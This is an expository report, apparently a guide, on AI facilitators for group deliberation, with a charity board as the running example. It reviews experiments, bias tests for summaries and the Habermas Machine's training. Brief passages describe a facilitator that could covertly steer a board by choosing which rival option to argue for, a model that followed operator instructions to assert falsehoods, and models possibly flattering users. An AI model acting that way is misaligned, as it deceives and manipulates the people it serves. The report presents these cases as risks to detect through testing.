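In the second charity experiment, many participants who preferred having a facilitator said it made the discussion more inclusive. One said that it "made sure everyone was heard". But messages were spread about as unevenly among members with a facilitator as without one. The average variance in how many messages each member sent was 2.2 without a facilitator, 2.4 with the summarising one and 2.1 with the questioning one. Members also sent slightly fewer messages in total with a facilitator, 14 instead of 15.

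The evidence that members felt more included with a facilitator comes from their written reasons for preferring one, not from their ratings. On average, they rated how far they had felt heard at 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either version. Members who preferred no facilitator didn't mention inclusion, and mostly wrote that their group already agreed. Those who did mention it may have been praising the facilitator's manner, such as thanking members by name, rather than reporting a change in their own experience.

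Members can send equal numbers of messages without having equal influence. A member who speaks once, to say that the landlord plans to sell, may matter more than one who speaks ten times. In the city experiment, the AI facilitator made it more likely that everyone would contribute a new fact, but members didn't rate their own contribution or influence any higher. Members can therefore fail to notice that a facilitator has improved participation, and they can also think a facilitator is inclusive when participation hasn't improved.

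A board should measure how many members spoke separately from how many introduced a fact or reason that nobody else had mentioned. The facilitator can count both after the meeting and check whose points made it into the final decision. Members can then say privately whether they had wanted to raise anything but didn't, which is more useful to ask than whether they liked the facilitator.

### Speaking publicly or privately

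In the hiring experiment, private and shared facilitators produced the same number of correct decisions but seemed to help in different ways. Groups with a shared facilitator revealed more private facts. After adjusting for the amount of discussion, groups with private facilitators repeated facts already known to everyone about half as often as unfacilitated groups did. Members liked the shared facilitator better on seven of eight measures, especially the sense of working with it. Some members with private facilitators disliked that theirs "had different responses for every group member".

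That complaint has merit. When a private facilitator argued the other side, it built its case on facts that its own member held, so three members could read three different arguments, and none could check what the others had seen. On a board, supporters of staff pay would have good reason to object if the facilitator had privately given the site's supporters arguments for the reserve.

Public messages are harder on quiet people. Some members of the city groups said a public prompt reminded them to share more, but another wrote that "it made me feel a bit pressured... like it singled me out". The hiring study cites earlier research in which private nudges worked better than public ones, though people found the private ones less transparent.

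The facilitator should give recaps and challenges publicly, because they concern everyone, but send a quiet member the first invitation to speak privately. The invitation should use the same neutral words for everyone, such as "Is there anything you would like to add before the board moves on?" A member who doesn't reply may have nothing to say, but the facilitator can still ask the whole board whether anyone has something new to add. No experiment has yet tested this combination.

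### Preparing members before they meet

A facilitator can also do some of its work before anyone speaks. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, published in October 2026, tested this with 1,173 people in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three US policy questions, such as whether people should have to work, study or volunteer to keep Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with an AI guide that asked about their view, what they knew, what they were assuming and how someone might disagree. Others answered the same questions in writing without AI, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Every group then had a ten-minute text discussion with no facilitator.

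The researchers measured the discussions with the Discourse Quality Index, a way of scoring political debate that political scientists first developed for parliaments. The version for this experiment gives each relevant message a score on seven points:

- how far it engages with the conversation
- how fully it gives reasons
- whether those reasons appeal to the common good or to narrower interests
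- respect for the groups that the policy affects
- respect for other people's demands
- respect for counterarguments
- effort to find a solution that others could accept

If $s_{mk}$ is the score of message $m$ on point $k$, and a group sends $M$ relevant messages, the group's score is

$$\text{DQI} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{7}s_{mk}.$$

Messages such as "I'm against it" score low. A message scores high if it acknowledges the benefits of facial recognition and then proposes a narrower use that requires a warrant.

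Groups that reflected with the AI scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that watched the video, and 0.27 higher than those that reflected in writing. The 0.31 effect is modest. It means that about 62 percent of the AI-guided groups did better than the typical video group, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. Written reflection alone made no detectable difference. The AI guide's benefit appeared only in groups whose members disagreed at the start, so the guide suits a divided board.

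Bächtiger and Lindell note that researchers have set no threshold on the index for good deliberation, and quote the political theorist John Dryzek calling the index "just a comparative measure". It also doesn't measure whether a group made a good decision. In this experiment, the same AI model guided the reflection and scored the discussions, so it might have given higher scores to habits it had encouraged. The researchers compared its scores with another model's, checked a sample of 108 messages by hand, and report that the scoring was reliable.

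There was little sign that the AI steered members' opinions, which by the end had moved about equally far and in the same direction in every condition. Members who reflected with the AI did change their minds earlier. Before the discussion began, 30 percent of them had changed their rating of the policy, compared with 17 percent of those who watched the video. The similar final opinions are reassuring for the three policies tested, but the AI had strict instructions to stay neutral, and an ordinary chatbot might behave differently.

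Private preparation could also help uncover the hidden facts. A guide with the question "What do you know about this site that others may not?" might prompt a board member to mention the landlord. The member should still decide whether to raise it at the meeting.

### Is arguing the other side a form of steering?

In the hiring experiment, the facilitator played devil's advocate against an emerging agreement by naming a rival candidate and giving strong reasons for choosing that person. The rule is even-handed, because the facilitator would challenge whichever candidate was ahead, but each use still pushes the group in a particular direction. The Yale experiment with partisan moderators showed that a few short arguments from the person running a discussion can shift votes.

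When there are more than two options, the facilitator's choice of which rival to argue for makes this worse. Suppose the board is settling on the new site, which would beat staff pay in a head-to-head vote but lose to the reserve. Arguing for the reserve is then much more likely to overturn the agreement than arguing for pay. The facilitator has read everyone's rankings, so it could pick the rival that would win, and the board would see only a routine challenge.

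Whether a challenge helps also depends on how often the group's first agreement is right. Let $p$ be the chance that it is right. Suppose a challenge makes the group abandon a right choice with probability $a$, and move from a wrong choice to the right one with probability $b$. The challenge improves the group's chances only if

$$(1-p)b > pa.$$

In the hiring experiment, groups that agreed without a facilitator were right about 65 percent of the time. With $p = 0.65$, a challenge has to be almost twice as likely to correct a wrong choice as to overturn a right one to improve the group's accuracy. If a board's first agreement is right 80 percent of the time, the challenge has to be more than four times as likely. Good arguments should overturn wrong choices more often than right ones, but nobody has measured how much more often.

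The experiment can't show whether arguing the other side was the main cause of the improvement, because no group had a facilitator that did only that, or one that did everything except that. About 76 percent of members with a shared facilitator saw an argument for the other side, compared with 56 percent of those with private facilitators, yet the two conditions did equally well. This hints that these arguments weren't the main cause, but the conditions differed in too many ways to be sure.

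A defender of devil's advocacy would reply that staying silent also influences the group. If members are rushing towards the site because the chair spoke first, a silent facilitator protects the chair's advantage. This is a good reason to slow the group down, but the facilitator can do that without arguing for a rival option. It can ask, "What is the strongest reason against the site, and does anyone know something we haven't discussed?", so that members supply the content. If nobody answers, the facilitator can repeat an objection members raised earlier and identify it as theirs. Asking the same question about every option before the ballot also prevents an option from facing more scrutiny just because it was leading when the facilitator stepped in.

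Some groups will still want a proper devil's advocate. They can choose a member by lot or use a separate AI system, as they would if they wanted an AI's own opinion.

### Rules for the board's facilitator

The evidence supports some of these choices better than others, so a convenor should hold the weaker rules loosely.

| What is happening | What the facilitator should do | Basis for the rule |
|---|---|---|
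| Members are replying to each other | Stay silent | Less friction in *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, without random assignment |
| Members repeat points or ask what they have covered | Give a short public recap of facts and reasons | Part of a package that worked in the hiring experiment |
| Someone hasn't contributed | Invite them privately, then ask the whole board | Prompts brought out more facts in the city experiment; starting privately is a judgement |
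| Members begin to name figures | Collect a figure from everyone before showing any | Inference from the charity experiments |
| Members agree quickly | Ask for the strongest objection and any missing facts, without naming a rival | An argument about neutrality; untested on its own |

The board should also set a length limit, such as the 75 words in the hiring experiment, and let any member ask for a pause if the facilitator is interrupting. After a recap, the facilitator should wait for corrections before moving on, because a misquoted member needs a moment to notice.

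The board would also need to adapt the rules if it meets in person or by video, because a spoken recap interrupts the conversation in a way that a typed one in a chat does not. In those meetings, the facilitator could show its recaps on a screen and speak only when the chair invites it to or when a member has been trying to speak.

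## Testing whether a facilitator is faithful

A convenor who writes all of these rules into the facilitator's instructions still has to check whether the facilitator follows them. The convenor can spot a wrong figure in a single transcript, but usually can't spot a lean towards one option that way, because each summary or question looks reasonable on its own. To find a lean, the convenor has to change one thing at a time and compare what the facilitator does. Much of this testing needs only a practice transcript, though some questions take hundreds of groups to answer.

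### Before the first meeting

The practice transcript can come from an old meeting, or the convenor can write one. The facilitator should first summarise it about 20 times with nothing changed. Language models can produce different text from the same input, so these summaries show how much variation to expect by chance. In the other tests, a difference matters only if it is larger than this variation.

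| Test | What stays the same | What to compare | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Everything | Summaries from separate runs | A key reason comes and goes |
| Swap who holds which view | The remarks and their order | Summaries before and after two members exchange views | The chair's view gets more space, whatever it is |
| Shuffle | The remarks and who made them | Summaries of the remarks in different orders | Early remarks get more space or stronger wording |
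| Reword | A remark's meaning, speaker and place | Summaries with a plain and a polished version | Only the polished version survives |
| Plant a view | Everything except one remark | Summaries with the planted remark and with a matched one | The view disappears, weakens or changes sides |

The swap test checks symmetry, which requires that exchanging who holds which view changes only the names in the summary. The convenor exchanges the names on the chair's remarks and the newest member's, runs the facilitator again, and switches the names back in the new summary. The new summary should then match the old one as closely as two runs on an unchanged transcript match each other. Remarks that reveal their speaker, such as "as chair, I think", need editing first. Another useful test swaps the sizes of the camps, so that the reserve has five supporters and the new site three.

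Comparing summaries of real records is a poor substitute for swapping the names attached to speeches. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five language models summarise 50 debates from the European Parliament. The summaries represented speakers from left-of-centre parties better, mainly because they left out less of what those speakers said. The models could be politically biased, but parties also make different arguments in different styles, and some speeches may be easier to summarise. If the same speech is summarised better under one party's name than another's, style can't explain the difference.

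The evidence is mixed on whether the order of source texts affects a summary. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (Ma, 2025) used 40 sets of three news articles on abortion, with one article supporting abortion rights, one opposing them and one neutral. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was told to represent all sides fairly and summarised each set in all six possible orders. The summaries resembled whichever article came first slightly more than the other two, and position explained about 4 to 7 percent of the variation in similarity. A separate score for factual consistency didn't show this effect.

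Cunningham and colleagues found clearer differences in the parliamentary debates. Two Claude models represented early speakers best, while two small models, Gemma3 and Phi-4, favoured the last speakers and ignored many in the middle. GPT-5 showed the least bias. But speaking order in a parliament isn't random, and those who open a debate may say more that belongs in a summary. Shuffling the speeches before summarising them rules out this explanation for the differences.

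By contrast, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found no consistent effect of order, perhaps because a thousand short comments contain so much repetition that a model can skim the middle and lose little. On a board of twelve, the sixth speaker may be the only one who mentions the landlord, and a model that skims the middle could leave that point out.

If a facilitator fails the shuffle test, telling it to be fair probably won't help. An instruction to "give equal attention to all speakers" had no significant effect on order bias in any of the five models that Cunningham and colleagues tested. It did help to have the model summarise each speech separately, then combine the issues, positions, arguments and proposals, and only then write up the debate. By their regression estimates for Claude Sonnet 4, this raised accuracy for a speaker halfway through the debate from about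 0.17 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered it for the first speaker from 0.46 to 0.38.

For the rewording test, the convenor writes a second version of one remark, perhaps hesitant where the original was confident. Two people who haven't seen the summaries should confirm that both versions mean the same thing. *Stance Drift* (2026) describes a way to check whether an AI's wording preserves a stance. For each of 114 debate topics, a model writes an argument from an assigned stance. In a separate call, the same model receives only the topic and the argument, and picks the stance from five options. The researchers repeat this many times to estimate how often one stance turns into another.

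A convenor can do the same with the facilitator's paraphrases, but a different model or a person should read them, because a model may correctly interpret its own phrasing where people would misread it. The method also tests only whether a paraphrase preserves the member's stance, not whether it preserves their reason.

Groups that use several languages should test the facilitator in each one. In the parliamentary debates, the larger models represented speakers of less widely used languages less accurately, even when working from official English translations. Some of that gap may come from the translations or from the scoring software, which is weaker in those languages.

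### A planted view, worked through

An automated check for a planted view can easily fail to detect that the view is missing. Aghaebe and colleagues cite earlier research in which summaries suppressed minority views while still closely resembling their sources. Cunningham and colleagues use an invented debate between three people about spending money on doughnuts to show how this happens.

| Summary of the doughnut debate | Score for the whole text | Score speaker by speaker |
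|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Swaps two speakers' opinions | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Leaves one speaker out | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Accurate paraphrase | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The usual score compares the whole summary with the whole debate, and it ranks an accurate paraphrase below a summary that reverses people's opinions. The speaker-by-speaker score uses a model to reconstruct what each speaker said from the summary alone, then compares the reconstruction with the original speech. It ranks an accurate paraphrase above the faulty summaries, but only slightly. For a small board, someone who wasn't at the meeting can do the reconstruction by reading the summary and writing down what each camp wants and why.

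Suppose the convenor makes two versions of the practice transcript by adding a different remark to each, in the same place and under the same member's name. In one version, the member says, "The landlord plans to sell the building next year, which worries me." In the other, the member says, "The landlord plans to renovate the building next year, which reassures me." Nobody else mentions the landlord. A checker reads, say, 40 summaries of each version and 40 of the original transcript, without knowing which transcript each summary came from.

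| Planted remark | States the landlord's plan | Mentions it vaguely | Leaves it out | Share that state it (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale | 26 | 6 | 8 | 65% (50–78%) |
| Renovation | 35 | 2 | 3 | 88% (74–95%) |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0% (0–9%) |

The facilitator reported the renovation 22.5 percentage points more often than the sale, with a 95 percent range of about 4 to 40 points. So it probably leaves out news against the site more often than news in its favour, although the difference could be small. About 130 runs of each version would narrow the range to roughly 10 points either way.

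The 65 percent is a failure regardless of the gap, because the sale could change the decision and the board will see only one summary. A vague mention such as "questions about the building" shouldn't count as a success, since it wouldn't prompt anyone to call the landlord.

The error range covers only chance variation between runs with this one pair of remarks. A facilitator might handle landlords badly and nurses well, so the convenor would learn more from ten different pairs with a dozen runs each than from 120 runs of one pair. The convenor can also give the same remark to five members instead of one, to see how much repetition affects whether a view survives.

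### What developers' own tests cover

AI developers run a kind of swap test on their models. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of prompts that make matching requests from opposing political perspectives, for example about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. The pairs cover 150 topics and nine kinds of task, such as persuasive essays and funny stories. A grader model checks whether the two responses are similarly helpful, detailed and well supported, whether they acknowledge the other side, and whether either is a refusal.

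In November 2025, even-handedness scores ranged from 66 percent for Meta's Llama 4 to 97 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports 98.3 percent, up from 94.9 percent for Mythos 5. The gain came from two kinds of request that fall outside a facilitator's job, those for humorous stories with a political point and those to persuade the user.

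The test's method is more useful to a board than its published scores. A convenor can ask the facilitator to help one member word the case for the site and another the case for the reserve, then compare the help each gets. This works particularly well for testing private assistants. But the published test grades single responses to short prompts, mostly about US politics, while a facilitator has to write one text for people who disagree, after a long conversation. A model could score 98 percent and still favour whoever spoke first. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* uses more open-ended and realistic conversations, but it leaves out web search, so it wouldn't detect a facilitator that looked up evidence for only one side.

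Graders make mistakes too, and even graders that usually agree can make the same ones. Anthropic's main grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed with OpenAI's GPT-5 on 92 percent of even-handedness judgements, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85 percent. But according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one response seemed helpful and neutral but didn't engage with the request. A grader could similarly pass a board summary that discusses the reserve politely but never explains why anyone wants one.

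The convenor's own instructions also need testing. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more likely than other recent Claude models to follow an operator's instructions to assert things it knew to be false, when it judged the harm low. A test under neutral instructions can't reveal whether a facilitator would do this. The board secretary should run the tests with the real instructions, then add a line such as "help the board see that the site is best" and check that the facilitator refuses.

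### During the meeting

Before members privately check the draft summary, each should write down their own view in a sentence, because people can talk themselves into accepting a fluent version of their opinion. The secretary then compares the results by camp. If two of the three reserve supporters don't recognise their view, the result isn't good, even if the other ten of the twelve members are satisfied.

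Someone the convenor didn't choose should check a sample of the links between the summary and the members' remarks, tracing some from the summary to the remarks and others from the remarks to the summary. A model can do a first pass. Cunningham and colleagues had three experts check what a model had extracted from summaries about 30 speakers, and the experts judged 96 percent of the extractions accurate. The experts agreed with each other about 93 percent of the time, so a second person should repeat part of any human check.

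A log of the facilitator's interventions can show whose side they favoured if it records which option each one helped. In the charity experiments, the questioning facilitator logged the problem it saw in the discussion and the remedy it chose. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* reports that the facilitator flagged unexplained or premature agreement 636 times and that its remedies closely matched the designers' plan. But the log didn't record which charity each intervention helped, so it couldn't have revealed steering.

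A person should record whom each intervention addressed and which option it helped or challenged. They should compare rates rather than totals, which can mislead because an option that members discuss more will attract more interventions. Suppose the facilitator asked for evidence after two of ten claims for the site and six of eight claims for the reserve. The rates are 20 and 75 percent, and the reserve's supporters would have good reason to ask why they differ.

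### Comparing decisions option by option

None of these checks shows whether the facilitator changes what groups decide. To find out, researchers have to assign groups at random to work with or without it and compare the results for each option. Comparing only average agreement can miss such changes. In the charity experiments, some charities' shares moved while agreement barely did. Invented results for 200 boards show how this can happen.

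| | 100 boards without a facilitator | 100 boards with one |
|---|---|---|
| Fund the new site | 45 | 36 |
| Fund staff pay | 30 | 30 |
| Fund the reserve | 25 | 34 |
| Decide unanimously | 60 | 60 |

With the facilitator, nine more boards chose the reserve instead of the site, an effect that a comparison of unanimity alone would miss. With 100 boards in each condition, a shift of this size could still easily be chance.

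Even this comparison can hide steering that depends on who is in the group. A facilitator that always strengthened the chair's favourite would push some boards towards the site and others towards the reserve, and the shifts could cancel out. Researchers should also compare how often the chair's favourite wins and how often the option with the most initial support wins. If they must prioritise, they should start with the options on which unfacilitated groups differ most, because the larger shifts in the charity experiments tended to occur there.

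### How many groups a comparison needs

If every group works under both conditions, researchers can compare each group with itself. The number of groups they need is

$$G = \left\lceil \frac{(z_{1-\alpha^*/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{d^2} \right\rceil.$$

Here $d$ is the average difference between the conditions, divided by the standard deviation of that difference across groups. $\alpha^*$ is the risk of a false alarm in each comparison, and $1-\beta$ is the power, or the chance of detecting a real effect of size $d$. The $z$ values are the matching points on the normal distribution, and the outer brackets mean rounding up. Halving the effect researchers want to detect quadruples the number of groups they need.

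The charity researchers used this formula to plan their comparisons of agreement, with 80 percent power. They split a 5 percent false-alarm risk over three comparisons in the first experiment and two in the second, which gives

$$\frac{(2.394+0.842)^2}{0.35^2} \approx 85.5 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{(2.241+0.842)^2}{0.19^2} \approx 263.3.$$

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
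| Effect the researchers aimed to detect | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Groups needed | 86 | 264 |
| Groups that finished | 68 | 225 |
| Chance of detecting the target effect with those groups | 69% | 73% |
| Smallest effect those groups could detect with 80% power | 0.39 | 0.21 |

The researchers recruited enough people, but they excluded every group that lost a member during a round. The resulting shortfall only modestly weakened the tests of agreement.

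Steering is much harder to detect. Each group discussed each charity only once, so no group could be compared with itself on the same charity. Comparing separate groups takes twice the number above in each condition, even for an effect of the same size relative to the spread. The test also has to limit the risk of a false alarm across all 18 comparisons of a charity's share. With roughly 75 groups per condition, the study could reliably detect only shifts of about 0.63 standard deviations or more. To detect a shift of 0.19, the researchers would have needed 814 groups in each of the three conditions, or more than 7,300 people.

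If we assume that unfacilitated groups' allocations to a charity had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, 0.63 standard deviations would be about nine points and 0.19 about three. A charity could therefore have lost three percent of the budget without the experiment detecting it. In a study this small, shifts that reach significance also tend to be overestimated. A supplier who reports "no significant steering" should say how large a shift the test could have detected.

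### Deliberative Polls as a standard

Comparing facilitated groups with unfacilitated ones can show that a facilitator changed decisions, but not whether the change was acceptable. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes judging an AI's influence by how closely it resembles the influence of a Deliberative Poll. In these polls, a random sample of citizens give their opinions before and after reading balanced briefing material, discussing the issues in small groups, and questioning experts with competing views.

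*DeliberationBench* tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with 4,088 people in the United States. Each participant rated proposals on one of 12 topics from 0 to 10, chatted with one of the models, and rated them again. Three-quarters were assigned to discuss the topic, and the rest talked about travel. The 65 proposals came from four Deliberative Polls held between 2019 and 2023. According to the list in the paper's supplement, more than half were about how chatbots should behave, and the others covered voting, energy, taxes and benefits.

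Opinions tended to move in the same direction as in the polls. The association was statistically significant for both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01), and it didn't appear among people who had talked about travel. Individual ratings changed by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 on the chatbot proposals. The six models had much the same influence.

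But the models did not bring people closer together. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but was essentially unchanged after the AI conversations. Opinions also became slightly more spread out, though not significantly more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but they didn't test this. If private assistants did the same for a board, its members would enter the meeting more certain but no better informed about each other.

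The standard's main attraction is that people can accept it without agreeing on which way opinions should move. Participants in a Deliberative Poll hear from people who disagree with them and learn relevant facts, so they plausibly change their minds for reasons they endorse. Requiring an AI to leave opinions unchanged would be worse. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt point out that this could reward a model for stopping people from changing their minds when they want to.

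But similar shifts can have different causes. A model might move people in the same direction as a poll through faulty arguments or by giving only one side, as Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge. It might also depart from the poll because it has better information. The polls also involve choices about what goes into the briefing, and Spada and Vreeland suspect that the moderators nudge people towards consensus, so the benchmark may partly reflect influence that a facilitator should avoid.

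The data also go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. All the participants were American, and another random sample might have moved differently. Hewitt and colleagues therefore don't want developers to train models to match the polls. They treat a zero or negative correlation as a warning and a positive one as some reassurance.

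The benchmark's greatest limitation for testing a facilitator is that each person talked to the AI alone. Nobody had to rely on its account of what others thought, or wait for it to invite them to speak. A model could do well on this benchmark and still leave the reserve out of every summary. Researchers could adapt the test by having AI-facilitated groups discuss the same proposals and comparing their shifts in opinion with those in the polls. That would help a convenor choose a model, but it couldn't check how the model facilitated this charity's discussion of its lease, because there will be no Deliberative Poll on the lease to compare it with.

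### What each test can miss

| Test | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating, swapping, shuffling and rewording | Unstable results, or unequal treatment due to names, order or style | A bias present in every version, such as always dropping costs |
| Planting a view | Loss of a known view | Loss of views nobody thought to plant |
| Developers' paired prompts | Uneven help for opposing sides | Faults in a long, shared conversation |
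| Asking members about their own view | Misstatements that members notice | Omissions of other people's views |
| Tracing sentences and remarks | Invented or missing claims | Influence on the discussion itself |
| Logging interventions | Uneven challenges and invitations | Whether they changed anyone's mind |
| Comparing groups option by option | Changes in decisions | Small shifts, unless there are many groups |
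| DeliberationBench | Individual influence unlike that of Deliberative Polls | Effects on a group, or bad reasons for a similar shift |

A board with one afternoon for testing should shuffle the transcript and plant a few views. Both tests check for errors that members are unlikely to notice themselves. The board can't run a comparison across hundreds of groups, so it should ask the supplier for one.

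A satisfaction survey is even easier to run, but it can't replace these tests. In the second charity experiment, average satisfaction with the outcome was 4.5 out of 5 with either facilitator or with none, even though the facilitators changed where some of the money went. In DeliberationBench, by contrast, participants rated GPT-5 lower than other models on most qualities, but its influence on their opinions wasn't significantly different from that of the other models.

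In the charity experiments, participants who cared more about how the money was divided were less likely to prefer having no facilitator, so people who like a facilitator aren't necessarily indifferent to the result. A survey is a good way to collect complaints that the facilitator interrupted or wrote too much, because participants could see this for themselves. But they had no way to know what their group would have decided without it.

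## Training a model to write for the whole group

If tests show that a facilitator keeps dropping the case for the reserve, the convenor can change its instructions or use another model. A developer can also train the model to do better. Training requires a score for each text, and the model learns whatever raises that score, including habits nobody intended. The developer therefore needs a score that the model can raise only by representing the members accurately.

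The most tested score is approval, meaning how much the members like a draft. Google DeepMind used it to train the Habermas Machine (named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas), which writes joint statements for a group's members to endorse or reject. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the system and a series of experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. The system uses Chinchilla, a language model from before 2024, so current models can probably write better statements, but its training method is still the fullest worked example.

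### From private opinions to a joint statement

Groups of up to five people used the system, and each question took about 15 minutes.

1. Each member privately writes an opinion, on average 65 words long.
2. A generative model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements.
3. A reward model, trained to predict how much people would approve of a text, predicts how each member would rank the candidates.
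4. The Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats this simulated election to produce several statements.
5. The members rank those statements themselves, and a real Schulze vote picks one.
6. Each member privately criticises the winner. The system writes revised statements from the opinions, the criticisms and the first winner, and the members rank those too.

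At the end, members choose between the original winner and the revised one.

One board member who supports the reserve said they would back the new site once the charity had saved three months' costs. The reward model should predict that this member prefers a draft that includes this condition to one that approves the site without it.

DeepMind trained the system on the judgements of 2,473 earlier participants, who had discussed 1,630 questions in 578 groups. The generative model learned from statements that participants had rated as high quality. The reward model learned from participants' rankings, which the researchers split into pairs. If $r_i(y)$ is the reward the model gives statement $y$ on behalf of member $i$, the predicted chance that the member prefers $y$ to another statement $y'$ is

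$$P_i(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i(y)-r_i(y'))}}.$$

If one statement's reward is one point higher than another's, a person has a predicted 73 percent chance of choosing it over the other. Training adjusts the rewards until these predicted chances fit the choices people made.

### Average approval or the lowest approval

The members of a group rarely approve of a draft equally, so a developer also has to decide how to combine their approval. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, built the system's predecessor and used a formula that covers a range of answers:

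$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha} + u_2^{1-\alpha} + \dots + u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

Here $u_i$ is member $i$'s predicted approval, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight the least satisfied members get. When $\alpha$ is 0, $W$ is the average. As $\alpha$ grows, $W$ approaches the lowest approval in the group. Suppose the board has two drafts, with approval predicted on a scale from 1 to 7.

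| Draft | Site supporters (5) | Pay supporters (4) | Reserve supporters (3) | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Open the new site now" | 7 | 2 | 5 | 4.83 | 2 |
| "Open it once we have filled the nurses' posts and saved three months' costs" | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.67 | 4 |

Choosing by the average rating selects the first draft, while choosing by the lowest rating selects the second. But when Bakker and colleagues tried different versions of the formula with real groups, they found no reliable difference in either the average or the lowest rating. They note that choosing by the average had already raised the lowest ratings above those of the systems they compared it with. Another possible reason is that 16 drafts from one model are too alike for the choice of formula to matter. If so, a developer should make the drafts more varied before adjusting the formula.

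The 2024 system instead uses rankings, which avoids comparing how strongly different people feel. The common criticism that the Habermas Machine simply maximises total satisfaction therefore fits its predecessor better.

### What the experiments found

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| AI statement against a human mediator's | Members preferred the AI's 56% of the time |
| Revised statement against the original | Members preferred the revised one 64–68% of the time |
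| Change in group agreement with the AI | Up by about 8 percentage points |
| Change in group agreement after only reading each other's opinions | None detected |

For the first comparison, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and randomly made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators had instructions and a bonus for writing the preferred statement, but they weren't professionals. Members endorsed the AI's statements more strongly than the mediators', even after the researchers allowed for the AI's statements being about a fifth longer. A separate panel of 155 raters found the AI's statements clearer and better at conveying the majority's view. The raters saw no significant difference on the two questions that matter most for fidelity, which were whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly and whether they included the minority's view.

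The agreement measure is the gap between the shares of members on each side of a question, so a group split 4–1 scores 60. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. Groups also seemed to converge when a human mediator had written the statement they preferred, so the benefit may come from having a mediator, human or AI, draft a joint statement.

The initial majority grew more often (in 29 to 32 percent of rounds) than the initial minority did (in 20 to 26 percent). The researchers also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Opinions shifted in a consistent direction on five of nine questions. For example, support for making asylum easier rose from 39 to 51 percent. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements had caused these shifts. But every group in the assembly used the AI, so nobody knows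 what the participants would have concluded without it.

To measure how much influence minorities had, Tessler and colleagues turned each text into a list of numbers and placed it on a line between "yes" and "no" answers to the question. They then estimated how much weight each side's opinions had in the group statement. Minorities made up 29 percent of members on average, and their weight was 0.29 in the first statements and rose to 0.36 after the criticisms.

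This is good evidence that the system didn't just follow the majority, but the measure covers only how far a statement leans towards yes or no. A vague statement halfway between two camps could score well without including either camp's reasons. The positions on the line also had a correlation of only 0.64 with people's own ratings.

The researchers also removed parts of the system to see which mattered most. According to their later essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, presented at a workshop in April 2025, the simulated election contributed more than training the generative model. In the 2022 system, by contrast, training the model raised approval considerably, and choosing among its drafts added only a little.

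### Approval is not fidelity

People can approve of a statement that misreports what they said. In an example from the 2022 paper, three people gave their views on whether to lower speed limits. One said yes, to cut pollution, fuel use and deaths. Another wanted lower limits in some built-up areas. The third thought the limits were mainly fine. The AI wrote, "We believe that speed limits are currently appropriate", and called for stricter enforcement near places such as schools. It also turned the first person's case for lower limits into a proposal to educate drivers about fuel and pollution, which nobody had suggested. The three might well accept this statement as a compromise, even though it reverses one person's answer and drops part of another's.

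An experiment in the same paper suggests how weakly approval detects such errors. The researchers secretly left one or two members' opinions out of some statements. Those members rated their agreement only 0.47 points lower on a seven-point scale than members whose opinions the AI had used. The difference shows that the system did respond to what people wrote. But half a point is a small penalty for ignoring someone completely, and a developer who tracked only approval could easily miss it. (Some of the omitted members probably shared a view with someone the AI had included, which would have kept the gap small.)

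In the essay, Tessler and colleagues reply that the system looks for common ground, meaning propositions people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing them deeply. Its statements are proposals that people can criticise or reject. This is a reasonable defence of a joint statement, but it doesn't apply when a convenor presents the statement as a record of what members think, a misuse that Bakker and colleagues also warned about. The board should therefore keep the summary and the joint statement as separate documents, and a developer should train and test a model separately for each.

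### Bland statements and the pressure to agree

A statement can also win approval by being vague. All twelve board members would endorse "We want a strong future for our residents and staff", but it would not help them decide. Tessler and colleagues note that their system's statements were informative in small groups, but warn that training for endorsement in much larger and more varied groups might produce short, bland ones. The worry is reasonable because their groups had at most five members, and fewer specific claims will be acceptable to everyone as a group grows.

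Some critics object to the goal of agreement itself. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the system gives a group no way to conclude that its differences are irreconcilable. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a related argument by Volpe, who says Habermas never made consensus the purpose of deliberation.

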